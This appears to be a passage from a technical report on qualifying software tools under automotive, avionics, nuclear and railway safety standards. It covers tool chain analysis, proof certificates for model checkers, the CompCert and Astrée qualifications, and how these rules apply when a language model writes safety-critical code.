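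Validation consists mainly of testing the tool against its specification. Bagnara stresses that the user must do this in the environment where the tool will run and with the project's exact configuration. The user must also define what to do about any malfunctions.

The configuration matters because C is in effect a large family of languages. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 decisions to whoever writes the compiler. Even with two options for each, there are 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations. One of these decisions is the size of an ordinary integer, which determines whether the slip function overflows. Changing one compiler option can therefore make the analyser examine a different program from the one in the car.

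How many tests are enough is less clear. Bagnara expects thousands for a tool that checks code against the MISRA rules, a widely used set of restrictions on C, and tens of thousands for a compiler. By contrast, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes validating a tool that detects violations in a driving system. The paper treats a subset of the possible test cases as sufficient because the aim was to demonstrate the tool's accuracy, not to cover every case. Choosing a subset is unavoidable, but the chosen tests could still miss a defect that depends on an unusual setting or combination of inputs.

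Many vendors sell qualification kits with test suites and document templates. Bagnara estimates that a good kit reduces the work by a factor of 10 to 100. He wants users to be able to add their own tests and to repeat any test without the kit. He calls "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because the user bears final responsibility and a certificate cannot cover a use its issuer never saw.

The team records its reasoning in an evaluation report and, if the tool needs qualification, a qualification report. An independent party then reviews the work.

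### Analysing a tool chain

A real project uses dozens of tools, and one tool may detect errors introduced by another. ISO 26262 specifies what the evaluation report must contain but largely leaves open how to do the evaluation. One early method, developed in an industrial project, based confidence in a company's tools on the verification steps the company already used, and added new steps where they would help. Later researchers concentrated on a gap in this approach, which is that someone has to think of a possible error before anyone can check whether a later step would catch it.

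In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch proposed two ways of identifying a tool's potential failures. They distinguished a potential failure, such as "file content corrupted", from a concrete one, such as one version of a compression program corrupting files larger than 4 gigabytes. The team needs a list of potential failures because nobody knows all the concrete ones in advance.

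The function-based strategy starts from the tool's internal functions. A compression program, for example, goes through the files, loads each one, transforms it and writes the result. Each function has typical errors, such as losing a file. The team lists these errors and works out how each would affect the output.

The artifact-based strategy considers only the tool's output. The team combines each part of the output with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", a technique borrowed from a hazard-analysis method called HAZOP. In the analyser's report, "too many" warnings means false alarms, "too few" could mean a missed overflow or a skipped file, and "wrong" could mean a warning attached to the wrong line.

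Wildmoser and colleagues tried both strategies in a large project at an automotive supplier. The function-based strategy took significantly more effort and produced many overlapping entries. For example, it listed file damage during reading, transforming and writing as three separate problems, although comparing the files before and after would reveal all of them. The artifact-based strategy gave more usable descriptions from the start. The function-based results were still valuable for tools that turned out to need qualification, because they identified which functions to test.

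Neither strategy guarantees a complete list. The researchers suggested comparing the results with a list of known bugs and having people with different backgrounds analyse the same tools to see whether they agree. They left both for future work, so it is unclear whether two competent teams would give the same tool the same TCL.

For the slip function, part of the analysis might look like this. The TD ratings are illustrative judgements.

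| Tool and use | Potential error | Step that might detect it | TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser: find overflows and zero divisors | Reports a fault that does not exist | An engineer examines every warning | TD1 |
| Analyser: same use | Skips a source file | An engineer compares the files in the report with those in the program | TD1 |
| Analyser: same use | Runs with the 32-bit setting | A colleague reads the settings in the report | TD2 |
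| Analyser: same use | Runs with the 32-bit setting | Every run includes the unrepaired slip function, which must trigger a warning | TD1 |
| Analyser: same use | Misses an overflow because of a defect | Tests at ordinary speeds | TD3 |
| Compiler: translate the code | Produces wrong instructions | Tests compare the program's results with the expected ones | TD1 |

Wildmoser and colleagues calculate the TCL from a list like this. When several steps could detect the same error, the most effective one counts, so the wrong setting gets TD1. The whole use gets the worst TD of any of its errors, which here is TD3 for the overflow that the analyser misses. Combined with TI2, this puts the analyser at TCL3, even though its other errors are well controlled. A tool with several uses gets the worst TCL of any of them.

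The team could now qualify the analyser, for example by validating it, or run a second analyser from another maker and have an engineer investigate every disagreement. If the team can argue that both are unlikely to miss the same overflow, detection of a missed overflow rises to TD1 and the first analyser drops to TCL1. The second analyser can also reach TCL1 because the first would catch the overflows it misses, so the project then relies on two unqualified tools.

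ZVEI accepts this reasoning for a pair of code generators because both are unlikely to fail in the same way. It also warns that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument. If the brake project stopped paying for the second analyser a year later, the first would return to TCL3 even though it had not changed.

Two tools can also share components. In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of compilers from different makers that use the same commercial parser, the part that reads the source code. They also warn that tests can miss a compiler defect, because the same compiler often translates both the product and the test program that compares the product's results with the expected ones. The defect could damage the comparison and let a faulty product pass. They suggest repeating the tests at least once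 before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool.

The paper reports an analysis of a real automotive tool chain with 37 tools and 136 uses. With only the company's existing checks, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. The company then added more checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, such as inspecting a log file for wrong compiler options. Ten of the 11 tools fell to TCL1 and one stayed at TCL2. The defects in those ten tools remained, but the project now had steps that the company expected to catch their effects.

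Evaluating a tool took two days on average. A simpler classification method had singled out 12 tools for qualification, which would take 120 days at an assumed ten days each. The paper compares this with a total of 60 days, but that total covers the evaluation of only 25 tools. Including the other 12 at two days each gives 84 days, which is still a saving. Neither the 60 nor the 84 days include the time engineers on later projects will spend on the extra checks.

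Most of the paper's authors worked for Validas, which developed the software for these analyses. The project's tool experts reviewed the ratings, but the paper gives no data on how often the added checks detect an error. An engineer who has read many correct log files may well skim the next one. If that happens often, the TD1 rating is too generous, and the ten tools should not have been exempt from qualification.

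### The third edition of ISO 26262

The twelve-week ballot ISO lists for the draft of Part 8 would end in early January 2027. Ward (2024), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, expected the new edition around the end of 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 for publication, but it also puts the ballot at the end of 2027, a year later than ISO does. ISO's schedule is the better guide to the ballot, though publication could still slip.

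Omnex lists machine-learning validation among the gaps the committees need to address, and mentions training data and changes in a neural network's behaviour. This appears to concern AI inside the car more than AI as a development tool. The draft's published scope does not show whether the TCL table or the four methods will change.

### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes by what they do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can end up in the executable program. A T2 tool helps with testing or verification and can miss an error but not create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute to the executable program. Slotosch and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation and offers no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. The analyser is therefore T2 even if other steps in the project might catch the errors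 it misses. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* says that T1 also includes tools whose failures the project is very likely to detect. That would make T1 resemble TCL1, but it does not fit Slotosch and colleagues' description of the classes.

For T2 and T3 tools, the user needs documentation of how the tool behaves and what restrictions apply, and must deal with any tool failures that could affect the executable program. According to Siemens, validation records should include the manual version, the functions tested, the test cases and any differences between expected and actual results. Evidence of successful earlier use can also count.

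IEC 61508 favours certificates more than Bagnara does. Its guidance says that an independent body will generally certify tools against set criteria, and that tools for every development phase should ideally be certified this way. A certificate can be good evidence of how the maker developed the analyser, but it does not show that the brake team chose the 16-bit setting.

The third edition will cover tools in more detail. The draft of Part 3 that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote has a new mandatory annex on tools that engineers use during development. It covers planning a tool's use and qualification, user documentation, and classification "in the usage context". That phrase suggests a move towards ISO 26262, but it leaves open whether later checks can lower a tool's class. According to the consultancy Gofore (2025), the more explicit requirements are meant to reduce the work each project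 does to choose, classify and qualify tools.

The draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) defines direct verification as checking a tool's output without depending on any other software tool, and indirect verification as checking it with the help of one. An engineer who works through the slip function by hand verifies the analyser's verdict directly, while one who runs a second analyser verifies it indirectly. This distinction makes it harder to overlook a fault that both analysers share.

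The final text of IEC 61508 Part 3 was registered for formal approval on 1 June 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

### Railways, nuclear power and medical devices

The railway standard EN 50128 also divides tools into T1, T2 and T3. Under its 2011 edition, as quoted by Bagnara, a company whose tool replaces manual work may check the output with the same steps it would use for a person's work. The company may use other methods if it can argue that the output is sound and that the replacement does not lower the software's integrity level. This resembles the avionics principle of equivalent confidence, and a checker's verdict alone is as hard to verify here as it is in avionics. UL also lists built-in tool functions, such as redundant code, as a way to prevent or detect tool errors under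 EN 50128. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and kept the three classes.

For nuclear power plants, IEC 60880 covers software that performs the functions most important to safety, such as shutting down the reactor. It does not give tools a numbered level. How reliable a tool needs to be depends on what a fault in it could cause, how likely that fault is to lead to one in the safety software, and which other tools or processes would limit the damage. Later checks therefore matter, as they do for TD, but engineers weigh the factors without a table. Nuclear regulators from several countries publish a common position on licensing safety-critical software, which includes their expectations for tools.

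The main software standard in medicine is IEC 62304. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised separate guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. It applies to software that manufacturers use in production or in their quality systems, not to software inside a device. A manufacturer identifies the software's purpose and decides whether its failure could foreseeably compromise patients' safety. If it could, the manufacturer needs more rigorous testing and records. Otherwise, lighter testing is enough. The guidance typically covers factory equipment and record-keeping systems, so it is only a loose parallel to qualifying a code analyser.

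### The same tools under three standards

The analyser for the slip function shows how differently the standards treat a checker:

| Standard | What determines the rating | Effect of other checks | Analyser for the most critical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | What the tool could do, the credit claimed and the software level | No qualification if someone verifies the tool's output | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team uses the result to cut back another process |
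| ISO 26262 | Whether the tool could do harm and whether the project would notice | Can lower the rating to TCL1 | TCL3 if nothing else looks for overflows |
| IEC 61508, second edition | The tool's role | None on the class, but they can reduce the effect of a failure | T2 |

Lawford compared the standards using the Tabular Expression Toolbox and another research tool, QuantUM, which analyses a system model for combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. He assumed a typical development process and the most critical kind of software under each standard, and he called the work preliminary.

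| Tool and use | DO-330 | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantUM: analyse hazards | TQL-5 | T2 | TCL3 |
| Toolbox: check tables | TQL-5 | T2 | TCL2, with some doubt about the TD |
| Toolbox: generate code | TQL-1 | T3 | TCL1 |

Code generation gets the most demanding rating in avionics and under IEC 61508, but needs no qualification under ISO 26262. Lawford does not explain why he chose TD1 for code generation. Presumably the reason is that a car company would test and review generated code much as it would handwritten code. A company using AI-generated code could make the same argument.

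The gap is smaller than it looks, because an avionics team would have to qualify the toolbox to TQL-1 only if nobody fully verified the generated code. But DO-178C specifies how the team must verify that code. Under ISO 26262, the company needs a convincing argument that its process will prevent or detect the toolbox's errors, and that argument depends on the company's own estimate of how well the process works.

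The two checking uses, by contrast, get the lightest level in avionics, because a checker cannot put an error into the aircraft. Lawford rates them TCL2 and TCL3 for cars, because there may be no later step to reveal the errors they miss.

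## How formal verification tools are qualified, and what errors they have missed

A test shows that braking software works for the inputs tried, whereas a formal verification tool is meant to prove that no input can make the software violate a given property. A team with such a result has good reason to stop looking for violations, so a wrong result can do a lot of harm. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, therefore asks for evidence about the method behind the tool, which is not needed for other checkers.

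### What DO-333 adds

DO-333 lets an applicant claim credit for formal methods without justifying them as an alternative method (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, 2017). AdaCore explains that a supplement like this can add to the objectives in DO-178C or replace some of them.

In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to run three trials of the supplement. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes how each trial applied a different kind of tool to the same flight guidance system. One used a theorem prover, which helps an engineer build a proof and checks every step. Another used a model checker, which searches all the states that a model of the system can reach. In Cofer's example, the model checker had to prove that exactly one flight mode is active at any time. The third trial used abstract interpretation, which calculates, for each point in a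 program, a set of values that includes every value a variable could have there.

Whichever method the applicant uses, there must be evidence that it is sound. For abstract interpretation, the argument is that the computed ranges include every value that occurs in flight, though they may also include values that never do. In the slip function, if v and w can be anywhere between 0 and 30,000, the analyser works out that v − w lies between −30,000 and 30,000, and that the product lies between −3 million and 3 million. If these ranges fit the processor's integers, no execution can overflow. Otherwise, the analyser prints a warning. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes the same principle in Astrée, a commercial analyser. If Astrée reports nothing, the program has no run-time error of the kinds it covers.

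Soundness also depends on how people use a method. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, the summary of the 2015 seminar, warns that a method that is sound for one type of problem can be inherently unsound for another. For example, bounded model checking considers executions only up to a fixed number of steps, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC*. Suppose the anti-skid computer adds 1 to a 16-bit counter at every step, so that the counter overflows on step 32,768. A bounded model checker with a limit of 100 steps correctly reports that no overflow occurs in the first 100. An engineer who takes this to mean that no overflow ever occurs will miss the fault.

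Testing the tool on examples would reveal this limit only if someone happened to choose the right one. If a user ran the model checker on 600 short programs, each with an overflow in its first 100 steps, it would find all 600 overflows. Even a perfect score on a representative sample could only put an upper bound on the miss rate. Because the number of possible programs is unlimited, only an argument about the method can cover them all.

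DO-333 leaves the tool's implementation to tool qualification. A project may therefore have a rigorous proof that the method misses no errors, but only a few hundred tests to show that the tool implements the method correctly.

### Obstacles to qualifying formal tools

In April 2015, 28 people from universities, research institutes, avionics companies and tool vendors met at Dagstuhl. One obstacle they discussed was that most avionics developers don't know which formal tools suit which problems. Researchers generally understand when a method is sound, but nobody has collected this knowledge where an engineer could easily find it. Schloss Dagstuhl considers it unrealistic to expect avionics developers to construct a soundness argument without an expert's help.

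Qualification is also difficult because companies mostly use formal tools in chains, with each tool coming from a different organisation. The rules also differ between industries. The participants found that a scheme that looks less strict, such as the automotive one, can make formal tools harder to qualify because it does not address formal methods specifically.

They also worried about cost. Researchers tended to assume that qualifying a verification tool required as much assurance as they would want for an academic result, but the actual requirements are much lower. Cofer, one of the organisers, asked how to keep the high assurance that researchers already give their tools without "raising the bar" for qualification. If formal tools had to meet a higher standard than other checkers, companies might go back to manual review. That would make the software less safe if reviewers miss more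 errors than an imperfect analyser does, which seems likely for overflows. The argument against a higher standard is weaker when the company also uses the tool's results to justify dropping its tests.

### Qualifying a solver in the ordinary way

Many formal tools leave the hardest part of their work to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. To check the slip function, for instance, an analyser could use the solver to search for values of v and w between 0 and 30,000 that make 100 × (v − w) greater than 32,767. If the solver finds such values, the engineer can use them to trigger the overflow. If it reports that none exist, the analyser reports that this overflow cannot occur. If the solver is wrong about this, the analyser misses the overflow.

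Airbus wanted to use one of these solvers, Alt-Ergo, to help verify C code for pre-flight inspection on the A350 airliner. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the qualification work. The French research institute Inria wrote a 65-page description of the parts Airbus needed, including their rules of inference, and derived precise requirements from each section. Inria also disabled every feature outside the qualification and wrote about 600 tests. The work took two or three person-months and led the developers to review all of the solver's code and sometimes improve it.

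Alt-Ergo was a favourable case because it has only about 10,000 lines of code, which stay close to the mathematical description of the method, and its developers had proved its core correct with the proof assistant Coq. The major solvers have between 100,000 and 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code. If the effort grew in proportion to code size, qualifying one of them would take between 20 and 75 person-months. Alt-Ergo's qualification covered only version 0.94, and the developers would have to repeat the work for any later version. Tinelli considers this kind of qualification infeasible for the major solvers.

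### The NASA studies

Few formal tools had been qualified when NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the FAA, commissioned two studies of the problem. Both ran from 2014 to 2016, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*.

Rockwell Collins led one project on qualifying formal verification tools, with the University of Iowa. The team surveyed existing tools, identified obstacles to qualifying them and suggested ways around each obstacle. It then simulated the qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker that runs several search methods at once and relies on SMT solvers. In a further task, Wagner and colleagues had Kind 2 produce a proof certificate with each positive result, recording the reasoning behind it so that a separate, simpler program could check it. They wanted to find out whether a company could qualify that simpler program instead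 of the model checker.

Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. NASA lists two simulated qualifications from this team, one of the model checker Java PathFinder and one of CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. Bush, Oglesby and colleagues describe two further tasks in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*. The team assessed theoretical soundness problems in three categories of formal tools, and it looked for ways to reduce the risk when several tools form a chain. Such a chain could fail even if every tool in it were sound, for example if one tool proved a property for 32-bit integers and the next relied on that result for a 16-bit processor.

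Both teams published their simulated qualification materials to help applicants and regulators. The materials show what a qualification package for a formal tool could look like, but because the qualifications were simulated, no regulator had to decide whether the evidence was good enough for a real aircraft.

### How a proof certificate works

When a model checker finds that a property is false, it prints a sequence of steps that leads to the violation, which an engineer can check by running it. Most model checkers print only a verdict when they find that a property is true, without a certificate that would provide evidence for it.

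Suppose the anti-skid computer releases brake pressure in a repeating cycle and looks up each pressure in a table. A counter s gives the position in the table. It starts at 0, rises by 2 at each step and returns to 0 after reaching 8. Position 7 of the table is empty, so the property P is that s never equals 7.

P is true, but it does not follow directly from one step to the next. If s were 5, P would hold, and yet the next value would be 7. The model checker therefore has to find a stronger statement, φ, that rules out such cases. Here φ can be "s is even". The certificate that Mebsout and Tinelli describe in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* is simply a pair (k, φ), where k is the number of consecutive states the argument has to consider. For the counter, the pair is (1, "s is even"). Anyone who wants to verify it needs to make three checks:

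| Check | In general | For the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | φ holds in the first k states | s starts at 0, which is even |
| Step | If φ holds in k states in a row, it holds in the next one | Adding 2 to an even number, or returning to 0, gives an even number |
| Property | φ implies P | 7 is odd, so an even s cannot equal 7 |

If x₀, x₁ and so on are successive states, and T describes the steps the system can take, the second check is

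T[x₀, x₁] ∧ … ∧ T[xₖ₋₁, xₖ] ∧ φ[x₀] ∧ … ∧ φ[xₖ₋₁] ⊨ φ[xₖ]

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "implies".

The model checker can also keep P as it is and look at more consecutive states. If s is never negative, it can reach 7 only through 1, 3 and 5, and no state leads to 1. So if four states in a row are not 7, the fifth isn't either, which makes (4, P) another valid certificate. One of Kind 2's search methods tries larger values of k in this way, while another keeps k at 1 and looks for a stronger φ.

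The certificate protects against defects in the model checker's search. Suppose the counter rises by 1 at each step and so reaches 7, but a defect leads the model checker to declare P true. The certificate (1, "s is even") would fail the second check, because 0 leads to 1, which is odd. Any other φ would also fail at least one check, because a statement that passes all three proves that s never equals 7. The defect can still waste the team's time, but it cannot make them accept a false result as long as the checks are correct.

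Certificates are often much larger than this one, and the time to check them grows roughly with the square of k. Kind 2 therefore simplifies each certificate first. For 42 per cent of the models Mebsout and Tinelli tried, simplification shortened φ by an average of 74 per cent. In one extreme case it removed 236 of 243 parts, and in another it reduced k from 36 to 2.

### From the certificate to a small checker

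An SMT solver can make the three checks, but users would then have to trust the solver, with perhaps 100,000 lines of code or more, instead of the model checker. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore used CVC4, a solver that can write out a proof of each answer. Kind 2 combines these proofs into one text file.

The final checker reads this file and a set of rule files that define the permitted steps of reasoning. One rule, for instance, allows the step from a = b and b = c to a = c. The checker confirms that every step follows one of the rules. It does not search for a proof, so it can be far simpler than the solver. In the 2016 version, it had 5,300 lines of code, and the rule files had another 444.

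None of this helps if Kind 2 mistranslates the model. Engineers write their models in a language called Lustre, and Kind 2 translates each one into logical formulas before it starts its search. If the translation is wrong, Kind 2 could produce a valid proof about the wrong system. To address this, Mebsout and Tinelli had a second program, JKind, which a different team had written in a different programming language, translate the same model. Kind 2 then tries to prove that the two translations always agree, for the same inputs, on whether the property holds. This proof comes with its own certificate.

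Agreement between the two translations is good evidence that both are correct, but they would also agree if the two teams had misunderstood the same feature of Lustre in the same way.

### What a user of certificates still has to trust

Tinelli counts nine things that a user must trust to rely on an ordinary model checker, including its translation of the model, its algorithms, the code that implements them, and any outside solver it calls. If the model checker produces certificates, the user must trust only five: the logic, the engineer's model, the certificate's sufficiency as proof, the certificate checker, and the checker's input and output. The main gain is that the user has to trust a much smaller program.

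The engineer's model is on both lists. If it represents the slip function using whole numbers with no upper limit, the model checker will prove that the model cannot overflow, and the certificate will pass every check. The proof is correct for the model, but the arithmetic in the aircraft has limits and can overflow.

Some certificates also have gaps. In 2016, CVC4 could not yet produce complete proofs and filled the missing parts with a rule that derives any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli called the rule unsound and expected it to disappear as work on the solver progressed. Kind 2's current documentation, *Proof Certificates*, still mentions "trust" steps, which the checker accepts without proof. An optional setting makes the gaps smaller but probably more numerous. It is off by default because the resulting proofs are orders of magnitude larger and take longer to produce and check.

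The user also has to interpret the checker's output correctly. If the proofs of the property and the translation are both valid, the checker prints "success" three times and returns 0, the usual code for a program that finished normally. If the file contains only a valid proof of the property, it prints "success" once and still returns 0. A script that checks only the return code would therefore treat a result with an unchecked translation as fully proved. The tool operational requirements for such a checker should specify how many "success" messages the project needs and what happens when a proof contains a "trust" step.

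Mebsout and Tinelli tested only models that Kind 2 could verify within five minutes. They could produce and check a proof of the property for about 80 per cent of these models, and could also include the proof of the translation for about 60 per cent. Most failures were due to CVC4's limited ability to produce proofs. A project that relied on certificates would have needed another way to check the remaining models.

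The full process took less than ten times as long as finding the original result. In Tinelli's earlier trials, the largest model took 3,342 seconds to verify, 5,581 to generate the certificate and 10,628 to check it with a solver. The total is more than five hours, which a team could probably accept for an overnight run but not after every small change to the code.

Under the avionics rules, a company that uses a qualified checker to check every certificate from its model checker has a good argument that the model checker needs no qualification, because another tool verifies its output. The company can then upgrade the model checker without qualifying it again. The small checker would need TQL-5 or at most TQL-4, like any other checker. In 2016, NASA and the FAA were funding further work on using certificates to reduce the cost of qualification.

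An alternative to certificates is to prove the model checker itself correct. One research group did this for systems with a finite number of states. Mebsout and Tinelli argue that the effort is normally enormous and that any change to the checker means redoing some of the proof. Certificates require less work at the start, but the user has to generate and check one for every result.

### CompCert and Astrée in industrial use

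The compiler CompCert shows what a proof about a tool can contribute to its qualification. Although a compiler is not a verification tool, a defect in one can undermine a proof about source code. Even if the analyser shows that the slip function's source code cannot overflow, the compiler may introduce a fault into the program that runs on the aircraft. CompCert's developers have proved that its main translation steps preserve the behaviour of the source program. According to Kästner and colleagues, the proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

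In 2017, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert for the controller of diesel engines that supply emergency power to nuclear plants. *Formally verified compilation*, published by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, lists the grades as category A under IEC 60880 and SCL 3 under IEC 61508.

The proof did not cover every step from the source code to the finished program, so MTU divided the qualification into three parts. Tests covered the preprocessor, which prepares the source files. The proof covered most of the translation, and further tests covered the stages it left out. For the last stage, in which other tools assemble and link the program, MTU used Valex to compare the result with CompCert's output.

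The proof applies only if the source code avoids operations for which the C language defines no behaviour, such as dividing by zero. MTU therefore used Astrée to show that the code contained none of these operations. It qualified Astrée and Valex the same way as the compiler, by combining evidence of structured development, user experience and validation. AbsInt also advertises support for qualifying Astrée under ISO 26262 and at DO-178C Level A.

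Once CompCert was qualified, MTU felt able to turn on compiler optimisation, which it had previously switched off entirely because it could introduce errors. The estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28 per cent.

Aviation followed in early 2026, when CompCert was used for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional airliners. CompCert's developers say this was the first time anyone could claim credit from a compiler under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. AbsInt did the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the developers call it a "huge effort".

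According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), the applicant can use CompCert to help show that properties of the source code carry over to the compiled program, even with optimisation. Formal verification of the source can then replace some tests of the compiled program. The announcement does not give CompCert's tool qualification level (TQL). For Level A software, it would normally be TQL-1 if nobody verified the compiler's output.

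Even with a proof of this size, AbsInt tests the compiler. Its chief executive, Christian Ferdinand, said AbsInt did not expect to find bugs in the proven parts. But the proof depends on a mathematical description of the C language, and the tests help show that this description is right. Ferdinand added that safety standards require testing for qualification anyway.

Some companies qualify a tool that checks generated code instead of qualifying the code generator. Cofer points out that this could replace a TQL-1 qualification of the generator with a TQL-5 qualification of the verifier. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes an industrial tool, qualified under DO-330, that automates verification for real-time applications containing generated code. The approach is similar to using proof certificates, where a complicated program produces a result and a separate program checks it.

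### The record of missed errors

Formal tools contain defects that cause them to miss errors. Tinelli wrote in 2015 that people were still finding bugs in mature SMT solvers, and that a solver bug can undermine other tools, including proof assistants such as Isabelle and Coq when they use a solver's answers.

Users rarely notice when a solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution, because the report looks the same as a correct one. Researchers look for such bugs by random testing. A test program might start with a known solution, such as v = 20,000 and w = 15,000, and generate a complicated formula that these values satisfy. If the solver reports that the formula has no solution, it must be wrong. Researchers can also give the same random formula to two solvers and investigate any disagreement. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, but it can miss an error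 that both solvers share.

Random testing can show that a tool is unsound, but it can't prove that the tool is sound. The number of bugs it finds is also a poor measure of the miss rate, which depends on how often a project's own code produces formulas that trigger one of those bugs. The brake team can reduce the risk by disabling features it doesn't need, as Inria did with Alt-Ergo.

Kästner and colleagues cite studies that found numerous bugs in every compiler they examined, including some that silently produced wrong instructions. Before CompCert, MTU used a commercial compiler for safety-critical software. Although that compiler had been used for a long time, new bugs were still found occasionally, and engineers had to evaluate each one and sometimes change the code or the review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could keep using it and pay the supplier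 to check whether it contained newly discovered bugs, or qualify a newer version.

A proof greatly reduces this problem but doesn't cover every part of a tool. The July 2023 release notes on CompCert's website list fixes for minor issues in the unproven part that reads C code. It is unclear from the notes whether any of these issues could have caused CompCert to compile a program incorrectly. A company that had qualified an earlier version would need to find out whether the issues affected its project.

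A single solver bug can also affect several verification tools at once. Dantas and colleagues, who include the lead developer of the model checker ESBMC, compare ten software verifiers. Seven can use the solver Z3, although one does so only for certain properties. Four of those seven can also use the solver MathSAT. A team that uses two of these verifiers to check each other's results would therefore have to configure them with different solvers and record that choice as part of the qualification.

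Neither Tinelli nor Kästner and colleagues report a qualified formal tool missing an error in a certified product. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a missed error normally comes to light when a later check finds it or the product fails. A company that uses a proof to drop some of its tests has fewer later checks.

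## What the present rules require when AI produces the artifact

DO-178C and ISO 26262 predate the use of language models to write safety-critical software. Under either standard, a language model counts as a software tool, and one that could insert an error if its code goes into the product. As with any code generator, an avionics company can therefore either qualify the model or leave it unqualified and verify its output.

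Suppose the brake team asks a language model to write the slip function for the airliner, at Level A and for the same 16-bit processor. The prompt contains the low-level requirement, which gives the formula, the units and the range of possible speeds.

### Qualifying the language model

A tool that could insert an error falls under criterion 1, which means TQL-1 at Level A. Qualification starts with the tool operational requirements (TOR). In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) explains that the TOR for an ordinary code generator specify the code it must produce for each element that can appear in a design model. They also specify the order of the code blocks, the output files and the error messages. For example, they might require a subtraction block always to become the same line of C, which a tester can check.

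Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because its input is ordinary prose and its makers never decided which code each sentence should produce. The team could require that the code always implement the prompt correctly, but tests could not show this for untried prompts. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes EASA's CoDANN II report on machine learning, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The report was about neural networks inside aircraft, but a development tool built on a neural network has the same problem. There is also no detailed design to review, because the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer derived those from a requirement.

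The lack of a fixed list also affects what the company would gain. Pothon explains that the user of a qualified generator may be able to claim credit for some of the tests that DO-178C requires. The generator was already tested during qualification on files that represent each class of permitted input. Prose prompts don't divide into classes that one example can represent, because two prompts that differ by a single word may lead to quite different code.

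Repeatability is a smaller problem. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different code on different runs. The team could make the output largely repeatable by keeping its own copy of the model, switching off the random choice and keeping the computer it runs on unchanged. But as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, repeatability is not validation. A model with repeatable output can still write the same overflow every time.

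As Zietsman notes, a changed tool needs requalification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier evidence still holds. For an ordinary generator, the analysis may show that a release changed only the menus. But retraining a language model can change all its weights, so it is hard to be certain that any particular behaviour has stayed the same.

New models also come out often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists three major models that appeared between September 2025 and February 2026. Inria needed two or three person-months to qualify a single version of a small solver, and only as a checker. A company could avoid repeated qualification by using one old model for the whole project, but it would still have no way to specify what the model should do.

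### Leaving the model unqualified and verifying its code

FAQ D.7, in an appendix to DO-330, discusses how a company might use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Pothon works through what this means in practice, though his paper is not official guidance. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject, but its members disagreed so much that they withdrew the proposal for a paper of their own.

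The verification has to cover every DO-178C objective that applies to the output, and six apply to source code. The following table applies them to the slip function, with the overflow analyser as the qualified tool.

| Objective for the source code | What the analyser contributes | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Nothing | Compare the code with the requirements and look for functions nobody asked for |
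| Complies with the software architecture | Nothing | Check the flow of data and control |
| Can be verified | Nothing | Define rules for this and check them |
| Conforms to the coding standard | Nothing | Run a rule checker and review the rules it does not cover |
| Traces to the low-level requirements | Nothing | Confirm that every requirement has code |
| Is accurate and consistent | No overflow or division by zero | Establish the worst-case running time and the use of memory for the stack |

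The gap in the first row matters most for a language model. Suppose the model adds a line that returns a slip of 0 whenever the aircraft is moving slower than 20 km/h. Its training data may include many brake controllers with such a cut-off, but the requirement for this aircraft has none. On an icy taxiway, the function would report no slip even for a locked wheel. The analyser would still correctly report that the code cannot overflow or divide by zero.

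Pothon notes that such undocumented functions are difficult to cover in a checker's requirements. For an ordinary generator, the TOR can require the checker to report an error if the code for a given element is not exactly a given sequence. A language model can write the slip function correctly in hundreds of ways, so the checker would have to compare the code's behavior with the requirement. A formal tool can do this if someone has written the requirement in mathematical form; otherwise a person has to read the code.

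The traceability objective is also harder to meet than it looks. For an ordinary generator, Pothon expects at least a review of the tool's log of what it did. A language model can produce a similar record by listing the requirement behind each line, but the model generates that list too, so it may be wrong.

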